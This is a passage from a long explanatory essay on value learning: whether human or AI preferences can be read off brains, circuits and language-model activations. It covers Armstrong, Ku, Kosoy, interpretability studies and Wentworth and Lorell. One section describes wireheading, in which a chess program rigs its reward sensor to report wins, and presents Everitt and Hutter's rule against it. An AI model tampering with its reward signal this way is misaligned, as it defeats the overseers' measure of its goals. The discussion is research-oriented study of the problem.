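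Armstrong says we can choose to treat these labels as what someone really wants. He told the Future of Life Institute that he had located where human preferences reside, "or where we can assume that human preferences reside". In his 2019 research agenda, he calls this a normative assumption and says that nothing in the universe compels anyone to make it.

### Building a utility function for Ines

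Armstrong aims to turn a person's proto-preferences, which he calls partial preferences, into one utility function. He doesn't think people already have utility functions. He wants one because he expects other kinds of preferences to drift once people or machines can modify themselves.

At any moment Ines has only a few models in mind, so the AI would have to work out how she would respond to short hypothetical questions. Armstrong wants them short because a long build-up can create a new preference. The AI would then group similar preferences, extend each group to cover every situation, weight them by their strength and add them up. Meta-preferences, which are preferences about her own preferences, would change the weights. Suppose health counts 3 in favour of the gym and comfort counts 4 in favour of the sofa, so the sofa wins. If Ines would like comfort to matter half as much, its weight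 falls to 2 and the gym wins.

Armstrong thinks preferences about what sort of person to be, such as wanting to believe only the truth, are more fragile than others, so his default method avoids sacrificing any one of them for a large gain elsewhere. Some preferences are also circular. *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited* gives the example of someone who thinks Australia's cities get nicer as you go clockwise along the coast. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, Armstrong tried the procedure on a simple agent with contradictory and incomplete preferences, and came to suspect there was a cleaner way to combine them.

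Armstrong regards contradictions as fairly easy to handle and gaps as much harder. If a dubious politician wins an election and starts to behave like an autocrat, citizens may have labels for tyranny and for ordinary democratic disappointment, but none for this case. An AI that scanned their brains would find no preference about it and would have to extend their existing labels. Armstrong admits that there are many ways to carry out the whole synthesis and hopes the choice among them won't matter much.

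### Whose model, and whose label?

The critic who had objected to inferring people's assumptions also asked why proto-preferences should be easier to identify than other preferences. Armstrong replied that the theorem doesn't apply to a method that looks inside the algorithm and assumes the labels there correspond to preferences. The critic found this definition usefully specific, but still asked what makes a model or a label a person's own.

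If Ines imagines what her flatmate would like for his birthday, her brain contains a small model of him, with labels for his likes and dislikes, which are not her own preferences. An investigator can't separate his preferences from hers by asking which labels affect what she does, because her model of his tastes determines which present she buys. The critic thought that separating them would require modelling choices and much better cognitive science than anyone has. Armstrong didn't answer this point. In reply to the critic's related question about reflexes, he said that reflexes embody no values, though people's attitudes towards their own reflexes are meta-preferences. That is a reasonable rule, but it is another assumption the investigator would have to supply.

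The critic also asked how labels could transfer to an AI. A person's model describes her own situation, and the AI will be in a different one, with different senses and tools. If the AI copies her way of building models, it will also copy her mistakes. For example, if her ideas about engineering rule out nanotechnology, the AI won't be able to invent it. If the AI builds better models instead, they may not contain the things she labeled. An AI that searches through far more actions than she would is also likely to find strange cases in which her models give bad answers.

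Armstrong answered with the example of a person who thinks, "If someone is drowning, I should help them". Each word stands for a category with both clear and doubtful examples, and the AI can take the preference to be strong for the clear ones and weaker as they become more doubtful. Armstrong expects the thought to divide into wanting the swimmer to be helped and wanting credit for helping. So the AI should try to enable the person to make the rescue, and otherwise save the swimmer itself, with nanotechnology if necessary.

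This works for a drowning swimmer, whom the person and the AI would both recognise. In borderline cases Armstrong relies on meta-preferences, but these are also labels in someone's models, so the AI has to translate them too. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) discusses his later work on the problem. If an AI's model of the world improves while its goals keep their naive definitions, the result could be disastrous, so the goals have to change along with the model.

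The critic predicted that most neuroscientists would say their field can't find the labels now and won't be able to in the next ten years. Armstrong was sure that neuroscience could establish, for example, whether people are telling the truth when they say that they regard the pull of arbitrary numbers on their judgements as a bias. But he conceded that he had been "a bit glib", and that reading people's models directly is science fiction for now. He hoped that the definition would still be useful, because it explains when a practical method such as asking people should fail. Despite all these objections, the critic said this was the approach to value learning they were most optimistic about.

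*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* suggests that most of the difficulty is in the extraction step. Human values appear only in descriptions more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics. An AI rewarded only for accurate prediction will tend to use a lower-level description, in which those values don't appear. To find someone's models and labels, it might first need an "artificial intentional stance", meaning the whole family of strategies people use to make sense of one another.

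A reader objected that he wanted his body to stay healthy, which is a matter of biology. The reply was that "healthy" is an abstract word. Someone who wants to be healthy might be happy to become a cyborg, while someone who wants to keep her organs as they are would refuse. With today's medicine, the two wishes may lead to the same choices. The reader also pointed out that people learn the values of foreigners whose brains encode the world differently. But we do this largely by talking to them and learning their concepts.

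### A diagram without its labels

In a public talk, Armstrong used a diagram to show how little an agent's wiring may reveal. Observations enter through an input device and feed into a box marked "knowledge". Some of this information also changes a box marked "preferences". Both boxes feed into the choice of an action, the action affects the environment, and the environment produces the next observation. Armstrong then erased the labels and asked whether anyone could put them back. No one could be sure of getting them right, because the "knowledge" and "preferences" boxes occupy the same kind of place in the diagram, so their labels can be swapped.

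For example, suppose Ines multiplies two stored numbers, the chance that a class will go ahead and how much she would enjoy it, and goes if the result is high enough. A chance of 0.5 and an enjoyment of 4 give 2. We would get the same result if we called the 0.5 her enjoyment and the 4 the chance. We can spot this swap only because we know that a chance can't be greater than 1. If she stored both numbers on a scale from 0 to 1, we wouldn't have even this clue.

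The boxes have parts of their own, and someone could regroup those parts so that most of the diagram counts as knowledge and only a small part as preferences. The agent's boundary is uncertain too. Drivers often say they can feel the wheels of their car, and the diagram doesn't show whether the wheels, or even the driver's nerves, are part of the agent.

After the talk, Daniel Filan, an audience member, said that we have a richer idea of preference than this. For instance, if you prefer something, you are more inclined to choose it. Armstrong agreed that we need a richer idea. He said that each further assumption removes a great many interpretations, but that the assumptions in his diagram don't remove nearly enough.

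Petersen distinguishes "indicative" representations, such as knowledge, which should change to fit the world, from "imperative" ones, such as preferences, which lead the agent to change the world to fit them, but doubts that the boundary is sharp. "Gather the purple berries" is an instruction to the parts of a system that control movement. It is also a hypothesis about how to get fed, which the system can revise if the berries turn out to be poisonous. So the same state may be a preference relative to the lower levels of the system and a belief relative to the higher ones.

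### Ku and the best rationalisation of a brain

For the MetaEthical.AI project, June Ku wrote a procedure in computer code for extracting values from a brain. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the adult brains in it. The AI then looks for a *decision algorithm* that the brain implements, which is a description in terms of preferences and degrees of belief.

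To count as a candidate, a decision algorithm must come with a translation from brain states into its own states. We can let the brain run forward and translate the outcome into a decision, or translate the brain's present state and let the algorithm run. Both must always give the same decision, so the algorithm must fit how the brain works as well as what the person does.

Many algorithms could pass. According to *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, Ku prefers the one that compresses the brain's workings well, has coherent probabilities, acts rationally to get what it wants, and explains as much of the brain as possible. Ku needs a criterion of interpretation here because the reversed Alice, who wants to lose but always does the opposite of what would make her lose, can have the same causal structure as the sensible one. Ku's procedure rejects the reversed Alice because she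 is irrational, much as Lewis's Rationalization Principle would. Ku acknowledges this by listing "maximizing charity" among the aims.

A second criterion determines which of the person's values count. Ku wants the utility function that the brain would reach if it made better decisions by its own higher-order standards, without unrelated distortions. The procedure simulates every way the person might develop and gives more weight to those in which she meets these standards and remains recognisably herself. When a reader objected that what one person calls a bias another may call a taste, Ku defined a distortion as any change in values that doesn't come from satisfying the person's own standards for deciding. This definition leaves less to the investigator's judgement, but the investigator must already have interpreted part of the brain as those standards.

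Nobody can run the full procedure. Ku says that one step requires computing Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can do exactly, and that even with an approximation, the other steps would take an astronomically long time.

### Kosoy and programs that beat chance

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, starts with a hypothesis about the whole physical universe, without picking out any brains in advance. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, defines a mathematical operation called the bridge transform, which roughly determines which computations a universe carries out. The idea is that a universe is running a program if the universe would have been different had the program given a different output.

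Kosoy's proposal PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance) uses this to find the people an AI should help. A *precursor* of the AI is an agent that could have prevented the AI from ever running. The AI looks for its precursors, decides which are human, and pursues a combination of those humans' utility functions.

To find an agent's utility function, the AI asks how likely a randomly chosen policy would be to do at least as well by that function as the agent's actual policy. The smaller this chance, the better the function explains the agent. We can try the measure on the Alice who always knows who has the better hand, using the reward functions from the earlier table. She has four possible policies, which we can treat as equally likely:

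| Reward function | Alice's total over both situations | Policies that do at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| Wants money | 1 | 1 in 4 |
| Rewards whatever she does | 2 | 1 in 4 |
| Always zero | 0 | 4 in 4 |
| Penalises whatever she does | −2 | 4 in 4 |
| Wants to lose | −1 | 4 in 4 |

The measure rules out three of the strange explanations, including the one in which Alice wants to lose. It can't tell whether Alice values money or is rewarded for whatever she does, so the method also has to favour reward functions that are simple or that would make sense in other settings.

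Under PreDCA, an agent wants what it is unusually good at getting. Kosoy doesn't require the agent to be perfectly rational, only to do much better than chance. She hopes to prove that a sufficiently capable agent's behaviour determines its utility function almost completely, at least in the limit. But this criterion may misjudge someone who makes systematic mistakes. PreDCA starts from physics, but it uses the physics mainly to find the program and work out what that program would do. So two Alices who acted alike in every possible situation would probably get the same utility function, whatever went on inside them.

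### Petersen and the frog with more senses

Petersen asks what kind of structure would leave less room for rival interpretations, though he doesn't offer a formula for finding values. If his frog snapped at the metal ball only when an infrared sensor also fired, "small dark moving thing" would no longer explain its behaviour, because the thing would also have to be warm. Smell, hearing and a memory of past catches would rule out more interpretations. If the frog left for another pond when the flies turned into metal balls, it would more plausibly be after flies.

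Petersen applies the same idea to goals. A machine rewarded for seeing heaps of paperclips may want paperclips, or it may only want to see them, in which case it could tape a photograph over its camera. If it is also rewarded for the feel of wire and the sound of clips landing on a pile, it becomes more reasonable to say that it wants to make paperclips. He thinks evolution did something like this with people, by rewarding food, sex and the care of children separately.

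But Petersen says that although those rewards led enough people to reproduce, which was evolution's goal, they point at least as well towards happiness. To say whether people want reproduction or happiness, someone has to choose a link in the chain of causes that runs from the reward signal out into the world. Petersen grants that there may be no definite answer about which they want. He has grown more sympathetic to Dennett, and like him thinks that more senses and more flexible behaviour make a single interpretation unavoidable in practice, but never in principle.

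He also needs a way to combine the simple goals into one complex goal. His example is the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who had to choose between staying at Columbia University and moving to Harvard. Petersen invents scores for three objectives:

| | Research | Comfort | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 |

Harvard wins by 67 to 61 with weights of 5, 3 and 2, but Columbia wins by 69 to 61 with weights of 3, 3 and 4. Petersen thinks the right weights are ultimately those that make a person's beliefs and goals most coherent overall. Coherence is his criterion of interpretation, and it would not appear in a list of the scores in Raiffa's head. He says the criterion needs to be spelled out further.

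### The same stance with better evidence

Kosoy's and Ku's methods may attribute different values to a man who loses money every week at roulette because he believes in a worthless system. By Kosoy's measure, he may be no better than chance at making money but very good at keeping himself excited, which would imply that he wants excitement. Ku's procedure can take account of his false theory, and may imply that he wants money. Two investigators, one using each method, could reach these different answers from the same full physical description of him without making an error. By the definition of reading off that Lewis's problem suggested, at least one of them would have added something to the physical facts instead of reading his values off his brain.

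A defender of the brain-state answer can reply, as Lewis would, that one of the standards is simply what "want" means. But nobody has shown that ordinary usage matches Ku's standard rather than Kosoy's, or that it is enough to tell Ines's own labels from those in her model of her flatmate. Until someone does, these methods are more accurately described as applying the intentional stance to better evidence. The better evidence matters because, once investigators have decided what counts as a belief, they can use the wiring to distinguish an Alice who trusts her cards from one who hopes to lose, even if the two would always behave identically.

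Armstrong doesn't claim more than this for his own method. One commenter on his agenda argued that the utility function would exist in the AI's model of the person, not in the person's atoms, so there would be no separate "actual preferences" for the AI to check its answer against. Armstrong replied that this was one reason he spoke of constructing the function rather than learning it.

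## Looking for goals in systems with every part visible

Armstrong, Ku and Kosoy would all need far more detail about a brain than neuroscientists can collect. Researchers already have every detail of some artificial systems. They can record every part of a computer chip or a neural network, change any part, and run the system again. If complete access were enough to show what a system wants, we could expect to find goals in these systems first.

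### The Donkey Kong transistor

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applies the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Jonas and Kording used a simulation that tracks all 3,510 transistors while the chip starts up a video game (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall). Engineers know exactly how this chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check what each method found.

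Neuroscientists learn about brain areas by studying what happens when they are damaged, so Jonas and Kording removed the processor's transistors one at a time. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games from starting. That leaves at most 385 that some games needed and others didn't. Each transistor belongs to a simple circuit, such as one that adds two digits, so it would be hasty to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor" because Donkey Kong needed its circuit while starting up. The processor runs Donkey Kong by reading the game's instructions from memory outside the processor.

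Jonas and Kording also treated a transistor switching on as if it were a neuron firing. Some transistors' switching rates varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel drawn, much as value neurons respond to the worth of a juice. But none of the five examples they show has the function of setting brightness. The correlation probably came from differences between stages of the game.

Other methods were partly right. A statistical test of influence between regions correctly found that the circuit that decodes instructions affects the chip's status bits, but in Pitfall it didn't detect the influence of the accumulator, which holds the results of sums, on the other registers. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some of the patterns matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These signals are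 real, but finding them doesn't explain how the chip carries out an instruction. Average activity in each region also showed rhythms like those of a brain, but the chip's rhythms were only a by-product of the computation.

The chip has no goals, but it helps separate three claims that people might make about a part of a system that does seem to have one. The part *correlates* with a goal if its activity helps an observer tell what the goal is. It *controls* behaviour if changing it changes what the system does. It *settles* the goal if the facts about it rule out other accounts of what that goal is. A transistor can correlate with brightness without helping to set it, and can control whether Donkey Kong starts without having the specific function of running that game.

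### Cheese or corner

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that does seem to pursue a goal. Other researchers had trained it to find a piece of cheese in a maze, always placing the cheese in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right corner. Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split. Using three measures of distance, they predicted with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether the network would reach the cheese. Always guessing that it would was right 71.4 per cent of the time.

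A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a grid of 16 by 16 numbers. In 11 of the channels, the high numbers moved when the cheese moved. To test whether the network used this information, Mini and colleagues replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

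They could redirect the network by raising just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers. It then often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that they hadn't found.

The channels therefore correlate with the cheese's position and partly control where the network goes, but this doesn't settle whether the network wants the cheese. If someone tricks Ines about where the gym is, she will walk to the wrong street, but only her beliefs have changed. The edited channels may likewise contain the network's information about where the cheese is. In Armstrong's diagram with the erased labels, they would fit the "knowledge" box at least as well as the "preferences" box. Another experiment supports this reading. Mini and colleagues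 calculated how the network's activity changed when cheese was present, then subtracted that difference. The network became much less likely to go for the cheese, and often behaved as if it couldn't see any. Adding the difference a second time didn't make it more likely to go for the cheese.

At least three accounts of the network's goal fit what it does:

| What the network wants | Why it goes to nearby cheese | Why it passes distant cheese |
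|---|---|---|
| Cheese | It has noticed the cheese | It overlooks the cheese and tries the usual place |
| The corner | The cheese distracts it | Nothing distracts it |
| Both | The cheese attracts it more | The corner attracts it more |

Mini and colleagues choose the third account, that the network has several goals which depend on context. This is a reasonable summary of its behaviour, and it doesn't require anyone to decide which moves are mistakes. But the other two accounts give the same predictions when based on the same distances. We can't use the training record to choose among the accounts either, because the cheese was always near the corner during training.

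### Fitting utilities to language models

Researchers can ask language models to choose between outcomes described in words. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, which included receiving a kayak and a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. The models had to answer "A" or "B". Mazeika and colleagues then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for wavering, and chose the values that best fitted

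P(x over y) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²)).

Here Φ is the function that turned offers of juice into probabilities in the monkey experiments. Suppose the average utility is 1 for the kayak and 0.2 for ten dollars, and both variances are 0.5. The expression in the outer brackets is then 0.8, so the model should choose the kayak 79 per cent of the time.

Larger models chose more decisively and more consistently. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled sets of three choices were circular, compared with the quarter expected if each choice were a coin toss. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. When the question was open, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

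Mazeika and colleagues then used linear probes, which are formulas that predict a quantity from a weighted sum of a network's internal activity. They trained the probes to predict an outcome's utility from a model's activity as it processed the description. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did, and Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the models contain representations of utility. The probes show that some internal activity correlates with the utilities, but that activity might represent something simpler, such as how pleasant an outcome sounds. They also trained one model further to change its choices, and its agreement with a simulated citizens' assembly rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. But this training wasn't limited to the activity the probes had detected, so it doesn't show that this activity controlled the choices.

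### When the question changes

Critics doubt that such choices reveal lasting preferences, partly because the order of the options can matter. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference. They average the answers over both orders and point out that the fitted utilities then predict choices better. But averaging would also improve the fit if the models had a bias towards one letter, so the improvement doesn't show that they were indifferent.

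A second worry is that the results may depend on how the questions are worded. Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities stayed much the same when they translated the questions, rephrased them, added typing errors or put them after long software logs. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) reports that testing several phrasings reveals inconsistencies in models' moral preferences that a single phrasing would hide. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) ask whether the cultural leanings that surveys find in a model come from the model or from the survey's design, and conclude that the usual surveys have serious limitations.

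A model's task can affect its choices much more than the wording does. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make similar choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no such task. Broad rankings of categories of outcome stayed the same across tasks. But exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region equal one life in another, typically changed by a factor of about 2.5, enough to turn a rate of ten to one into about four to one or 25 to one. In a related test that ranked countries, the smallest model was the least sensitive to the task and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the most. So a more capable model may make fewer circular choices in one setting and still change its answers more between settings.

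Someone who thinks models have preferences could reply that a journalist also chooses different words for a newspaper and for a friend, and that the model may likewise have one stable preference for whatever suits the task. An observer would then have to decide whether the task is part of the model's values or its circumstances, as with the bodily state of the salt-starved rats.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the preferences motivate anything beyond the choices themselves. Utilities fitted to seven models predicted 94.4 per cent of choices that hadn't gone into the fitting. Zhou and Ackerman then gave each model a writing competition and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. Judges, which were also language models, compared pairs of entries without knowing what had been on offer:

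| First version compared with second | Judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Outcome the writer ranked high, or one it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Appeal to do good work, or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, or no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is no better than chance. The models wrote better when told to, so they hadn't already reached their limit, and they wrote worse for harmful causes, so the promised outcome could affect their writing. The fitted utilities therefore describe how the models answer a certain kind of question, but are a poor guide to how hard the models work. The preferences could still be real, because a person who cares about poverty might also write no better for an imaginary sponsor.

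### A preference that can be turned up

The best evidence so far for something like a preference inside a language model comes from Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had two models choose between pairs of tasks, fitted utilities to the choices, and trained a probe to predict those utilities. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B.

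The probe's weights define a direction in the model's internal activity, which Gilg and colleagues call a preference vector. In Gemma, they added the vector to the activity for one task and subtracted it from the activity for the other. Gemma's chance of choosing a given task was about 99 per cent when the edit favoured that task and about 1 per cent when it favoured the other. A random direction of the same strength had no effect. So the vector controls Gemma's choices as well as correlating with its utilities. Similar edits produced no such swing in Qwen, even though the probe was more accurate there.

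The gap between correlating and controlling also appears in models other than Qwen. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) searched three models for directions linked to truthfulness and to positive or negative feeling. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the direction that best detected the concept was different from the one that best changed the model's output.

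Gilg and colleagues told Gemma to play an evil character and measured its activity as it carried out harmful and harmless versions of 500 requests. When Gemma was in its usual role, the harmful versions scored 4.52 points lower on the probe than the harmless ones. When it played the evil character, they scored 1.15 points higher. A probe trained on a separate program that represents the content of text didn't show this reversal, so the vector seems to follow how Gemma evaluates a task and not just what the task is about.

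But the reversal can be described in two ways. Gemma's preferences may have changed with its role, or Gemma may always prefer what suits its role, with the vector measuring suitability. Gilg and colleagues argue against the second description by pointing out that steering can make Gemma choose a task that goes against its character. That alone doesn't rule it out, since strong enough steering might make an unsuitable task register as suitable. They also found several independent directions that track preferences, and they claim only that such a vector exists, not that it is unique.

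This difficulty also arises for behaviour simpler than preference. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments in which the usual standards for explaining a network's behaviour from its inner workings did not lead to a single explanation. Different circuits within a network could reproduce the same behaviour, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the network's internal causes and effects. Stricter standards might leave fewer explanations, but researchers would have to justify those standards by something other than the network's data.

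Researchers can narrow the choice by looking for beliefs as well as preferences. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses probes to decode how an agent represents its surroundings and its plans, then judges its behaviour against those representations. If an agent walks into a wall missing from its map, the problem may be its map rather than its goal. This approach would have helped with Alice's poker hand, but someone still has to propose a goal and decide which activity counts as a map.

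### From machines back to brains

Brains differ from these machines in ways that could make their goals easier or harder to find. Jonas and Kording note that their chip has one kind of transistor, while the human brain has hundreds of kinds of neuron, and that a typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor. But brain areas may be more specialised than regions of the chip, so recordings from single cells may reveal more. The chip only started its games, without playing them, and Jonas and Kording say simpler tasks might have made the effects of removing transistors easier to interpret. They still see little reason to assume the same methods work better on brains, and they recommend trying new methods on chips first.

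Another reason language models are an uncertain guide to people is that they learn from text by many writers with conflicting values and can take on a new character after a sentence of instruction. Ines also behaves differently at work and at home, but she has the same body in both places, and its needs and innate drives persist when her role changes. If researchers can't find one settled set of preferences in a language model, that may be because the model has none, and it wouldn't follow that Ines has none.

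## Values as a summary of reward signals

Ines's body keeps producing reward signals whatever role she is playing. John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on AI alignment, think people treat these signals as evidence about their own values. In their 2024 essay *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, they add that values are real to the extent that assuming they exist makes reward signals easier to summarise. This resembles Dennett's view of real patterns, except that the pattern is in a person's rewards rather than their behaviour.

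Wentworth and Lorell started from a puzzle about how people learn what they value. Someone may think she wants to live in the country, try it, and find that she doesn't much care for it. She seems to have learned a fact about herself from evidence, but people don't seem able to infer what to want from facts about how the world is. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that rewards are the missing evidence, and that people reason from them as they do from other evidence.

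### An object that exists only on a screen

Wentworth and Lorell imagine a television showing a bizarre object called a squirgle. One-off computer code made the video, so there is no squirgle anywhere else. A viewer can still recognise the squirgle from one moment to the next, predict that a shiny spot on it will still be there later, and discover a scratch she had missed. If a sceptic told her there was no such thing, she could reply that the pictures would be hard to predict or compress without the idea of a squirgle. Similarly, Harry Potter exists only in books and films, but readers can learn about him and make mistakes about him.

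People learn about their values from their reward signals. Suppose Ines gets rewards from training with her friend, from long phone calls, and from a crowded kitchen. A single valuation, that company matters a great deal, might summarise all of these rewards. According to Wentworth and Lorell, her brain contains the reward signals and her estimates of her values, but the world contains no further object for those estimates to match.

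One reader pointed out that Harry Potter has an author, asked who fills that role for human values, and suggested evolution. Wentworth replied that the Harry in J. K. Rowling's head can differ from the Harry in her books, just as what evolution "intended" can differ from the values displayed in people's rewards. He means the values displayed in the rewards.

### New values, new beliefs and broken signals

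The screen helps distinguish three things that might happen when rewards surprise someone:

| What the viewer sees | What she concludes | A similar case with rewards |
|---|---|---|
| From some point on, a different squirgle | The squirgle has changed | Pregnancy or ageing changes a person's rewards for years |
| A feathery patch that is also in the earlier pictures | She has learned more about the same squirgle | A man who wants power finds that he hates stepping on people to get it, and realises he always would have |
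| Half the screen turns solid blue | The television has broken | Someone feels a rush from a drug |

The test that Wentworth and Lorell applied to the salt-starved rats distinguishes the first two rows. A mother's rewards before and after pregnancy are easier to summarise with two sets of values than with one, so her values have changed. A single set of values summarises the ambitious man's rewards throughout, so only his beliefs about his values have changed.

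The drug rush involves a different kind of reasoning, because someone who knows that drugs produce a rush can explain it without reference to her values. Similarly, when the pavement is wet, learning that the sprinklers were on makes rain less likely, because the sprinklers already account for the water. Wentworth and Lorell had earlier given the example of escamoles, a dish of ant larvae. A diner enjoys the taste but feels disgusted when she learns what she is eating. If she knows that people have an innate aversion to putting insects in their mouths, she can discount the disgust and go on valuing the dish.

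A reader asked how anyone knows that such innate reactions aren't values. The question is a serious one because, if Byrnes is right about the steering part of the brain, innate circuits also underlie the pleasures of sugar and company. Ines could then discount her love of company for the same reason the diner discounts her disgust. The fact that a reaction is innate doesn't by itself show that it is a fault in the signal.

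De Font-Reaulx thinks the target behind the rewards stays fixed, so he would say the mother has only received new evidence about it. He agrees that this target need not correspond to anything outside the mind. His example is Kurt, who does everything for the sake of holiness. We can fully explain Kurt's psychology even if nothing in the world is holy.

### A chess program that learns what winning is

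Wentworth and Lorell credit Everitt and Hutter's *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) with an earlier formal version of their model. *Wireheading* is taking control of one's reward signal instead of doing what the signal is supposed to reward. A clever enough chess program that receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss might rig its sensor to always report 1. In *value reinforcement learning*, the program instead uses the reward to learn which positions are worth reaching, and tries to reach those.

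Everitt and Hutter's example shows that this isn't enough to stop the program cheating. Suppose it can reach a neutral position or lose, and has two hypotheses about what the referee values:

| Hypothesis | Probability | Neutral position | Losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing is bad (true) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| Losing is good | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

If the program loses without rigging its sensor, the expected value is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1, or −1/3, so it should prefer the neutral position. But if it loses and rigs its sensor to report 1, the second hypothesis becomes certain by Bayes' rule, because only that hypothesis gives losing a value of 1. The program now expects a value of 1 from losing. It has tampered with the evidence to favour a goal it can easily achieve. Everitt and Hutter prove that, without a further rule, such a program values every action exactly as an ordinary reward-maximiser does.

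Their rule allows only actions that satisfy

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r and every situation s that the action might lead to. B is how likely the program thinks it is to observe the reward, and C is how likely that reward is according to its hypotheses about value. With the rigged sensor, B gives a reward of 1 a probability of 1, but C gives it only 1/3, so the rule forbids the action. The program can still learn from its rewards, but it can't choose an action because it already knows which way the action will push its beliefs. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in the fridge. Seeing milk should change your mind about whether there is any, but deciding to look should not.

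A program that follows the rule provably has no incentive to wirehead. In a small simulation with 20 possible states, the ordinary reward-maximiser always faked the highest reward. Under most settings, the program that followed the rule could choose only states with honest signals. The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward, and someone has to give the program a suitable set of hypotheses in advance.

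Wentworth and Lorell say that people avoid wireheading because they have beliefs about their values. The chess example suggests that people also need to know how their reward signals can go wrong. Everitt and Hutter say that a program with an accurate model of its sensor's faults could probably do without their rule, but they fear that such a model would be too hard to specify in most cases. People know something about how drugs distort their reward signals. The cases also differ because the chess program can be wrong about a referee's verdict, while no one has a correct list of Ines's values to check her rewards against.

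### Three senses of "real"

Steven Byrnes thought the essay's title promised more than its argument delivered. He distinguished three things that "real" could mean, and Wentworth restated them in terms of what would remove our uncertainty about someone's values:

- Complete knowledge of the physical world would remove it.
- Complete knowledge of some other world would remove it, even if that world were imaginary.
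- Supposing the values helps with prediction, but some uncertainty would remain whatever anyone observed.

Only values in the first sense can be read off a brain. Byrnes thought the essay argued for the third sense, although its comparison with Harry Potter suggested the second and its use of the word "real" suggested the first.

Wentworth defended the third sense as entirely normal. Scientific models often contain a *latent variable*, a quantity that nobody observes directly and that people infer from what it helps to predict. His example is the temperature of a gas. In suitable units, the velocities of the particles follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance T, where T is the temperature. To estimate T, we can square each velocity and take the average. (It is simplest to measure each velocity in one direction only.) Each squared velocity has an average of T and a standard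 deviation of √2 × T. Averaging N of them divides the standard deviation by √N, so

relative uncertainty in T ≈ √(2/N).

With 100 particles, this is about 14 per cent. With 10<sup>22</sup>, the number in less than half a litre of air, it is about one part in 10<sup>11</sup>. It never reaches zero, even though this toy world contains only the particles and we have measured every one.

Wentworth also thinks that anything real in the third sense is real in the second. We can imagine a program that stores a value for T and uses it to generate the velocities. In the world of that program, anyone could look T up. But this makes the second sense very easy to satisfy. If two accounts of Ines's values fit her rewards equally well, we can imagine a program for each, and a different account is true in each program's world.

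Someone might object that the temperature just is the average energy of these particles, so measuring them all leaves nothing uncertain. Similarly, if Ines's values just are the shortest summary of her rewards, a full record of the rewards would settle them in the first sense, apart from ties, once we had agreed how to measure length. Wentworth instead treats the rewards as evidence of her values, so we could still be uncertain about her values even with a complete record.

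### Is a life more like a hundred particles or a litre of air?

If values are like temperature, the remaining uncertainty might be too small to matter for some values but not for others. Suppose Ines receives one informative reward for every minute she is awake over 30 years. That is about 10.5 million rewards, and if they were as independent as gas particles, the formula would give an uncertainty of about 0.04 per cent. If only 100 of them were about living abroad, the uncertainty about how much she values living abroad would be 14 per cent. So Ines could know very precisely how much she likes company and still have only a rough idea of whether she would be happy in Lisbon.

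But more rewards won't settle every question. A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's earlier essay imagined someone who loves singing but finds it meaningless when he is ill. Perhaps the illness disrupts his reward signals, or perhaps he values singing only while he is healthy. Both accounts predict the same rewards. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × (how well the first account predicts the rewards ÷ how well the second does).

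The fraction is 1 after one illness or a thousand, so the odds never change. The reader thought people do disagree in this way, for example about whether a lifetime of perfect simulated experiences would give them what they value.

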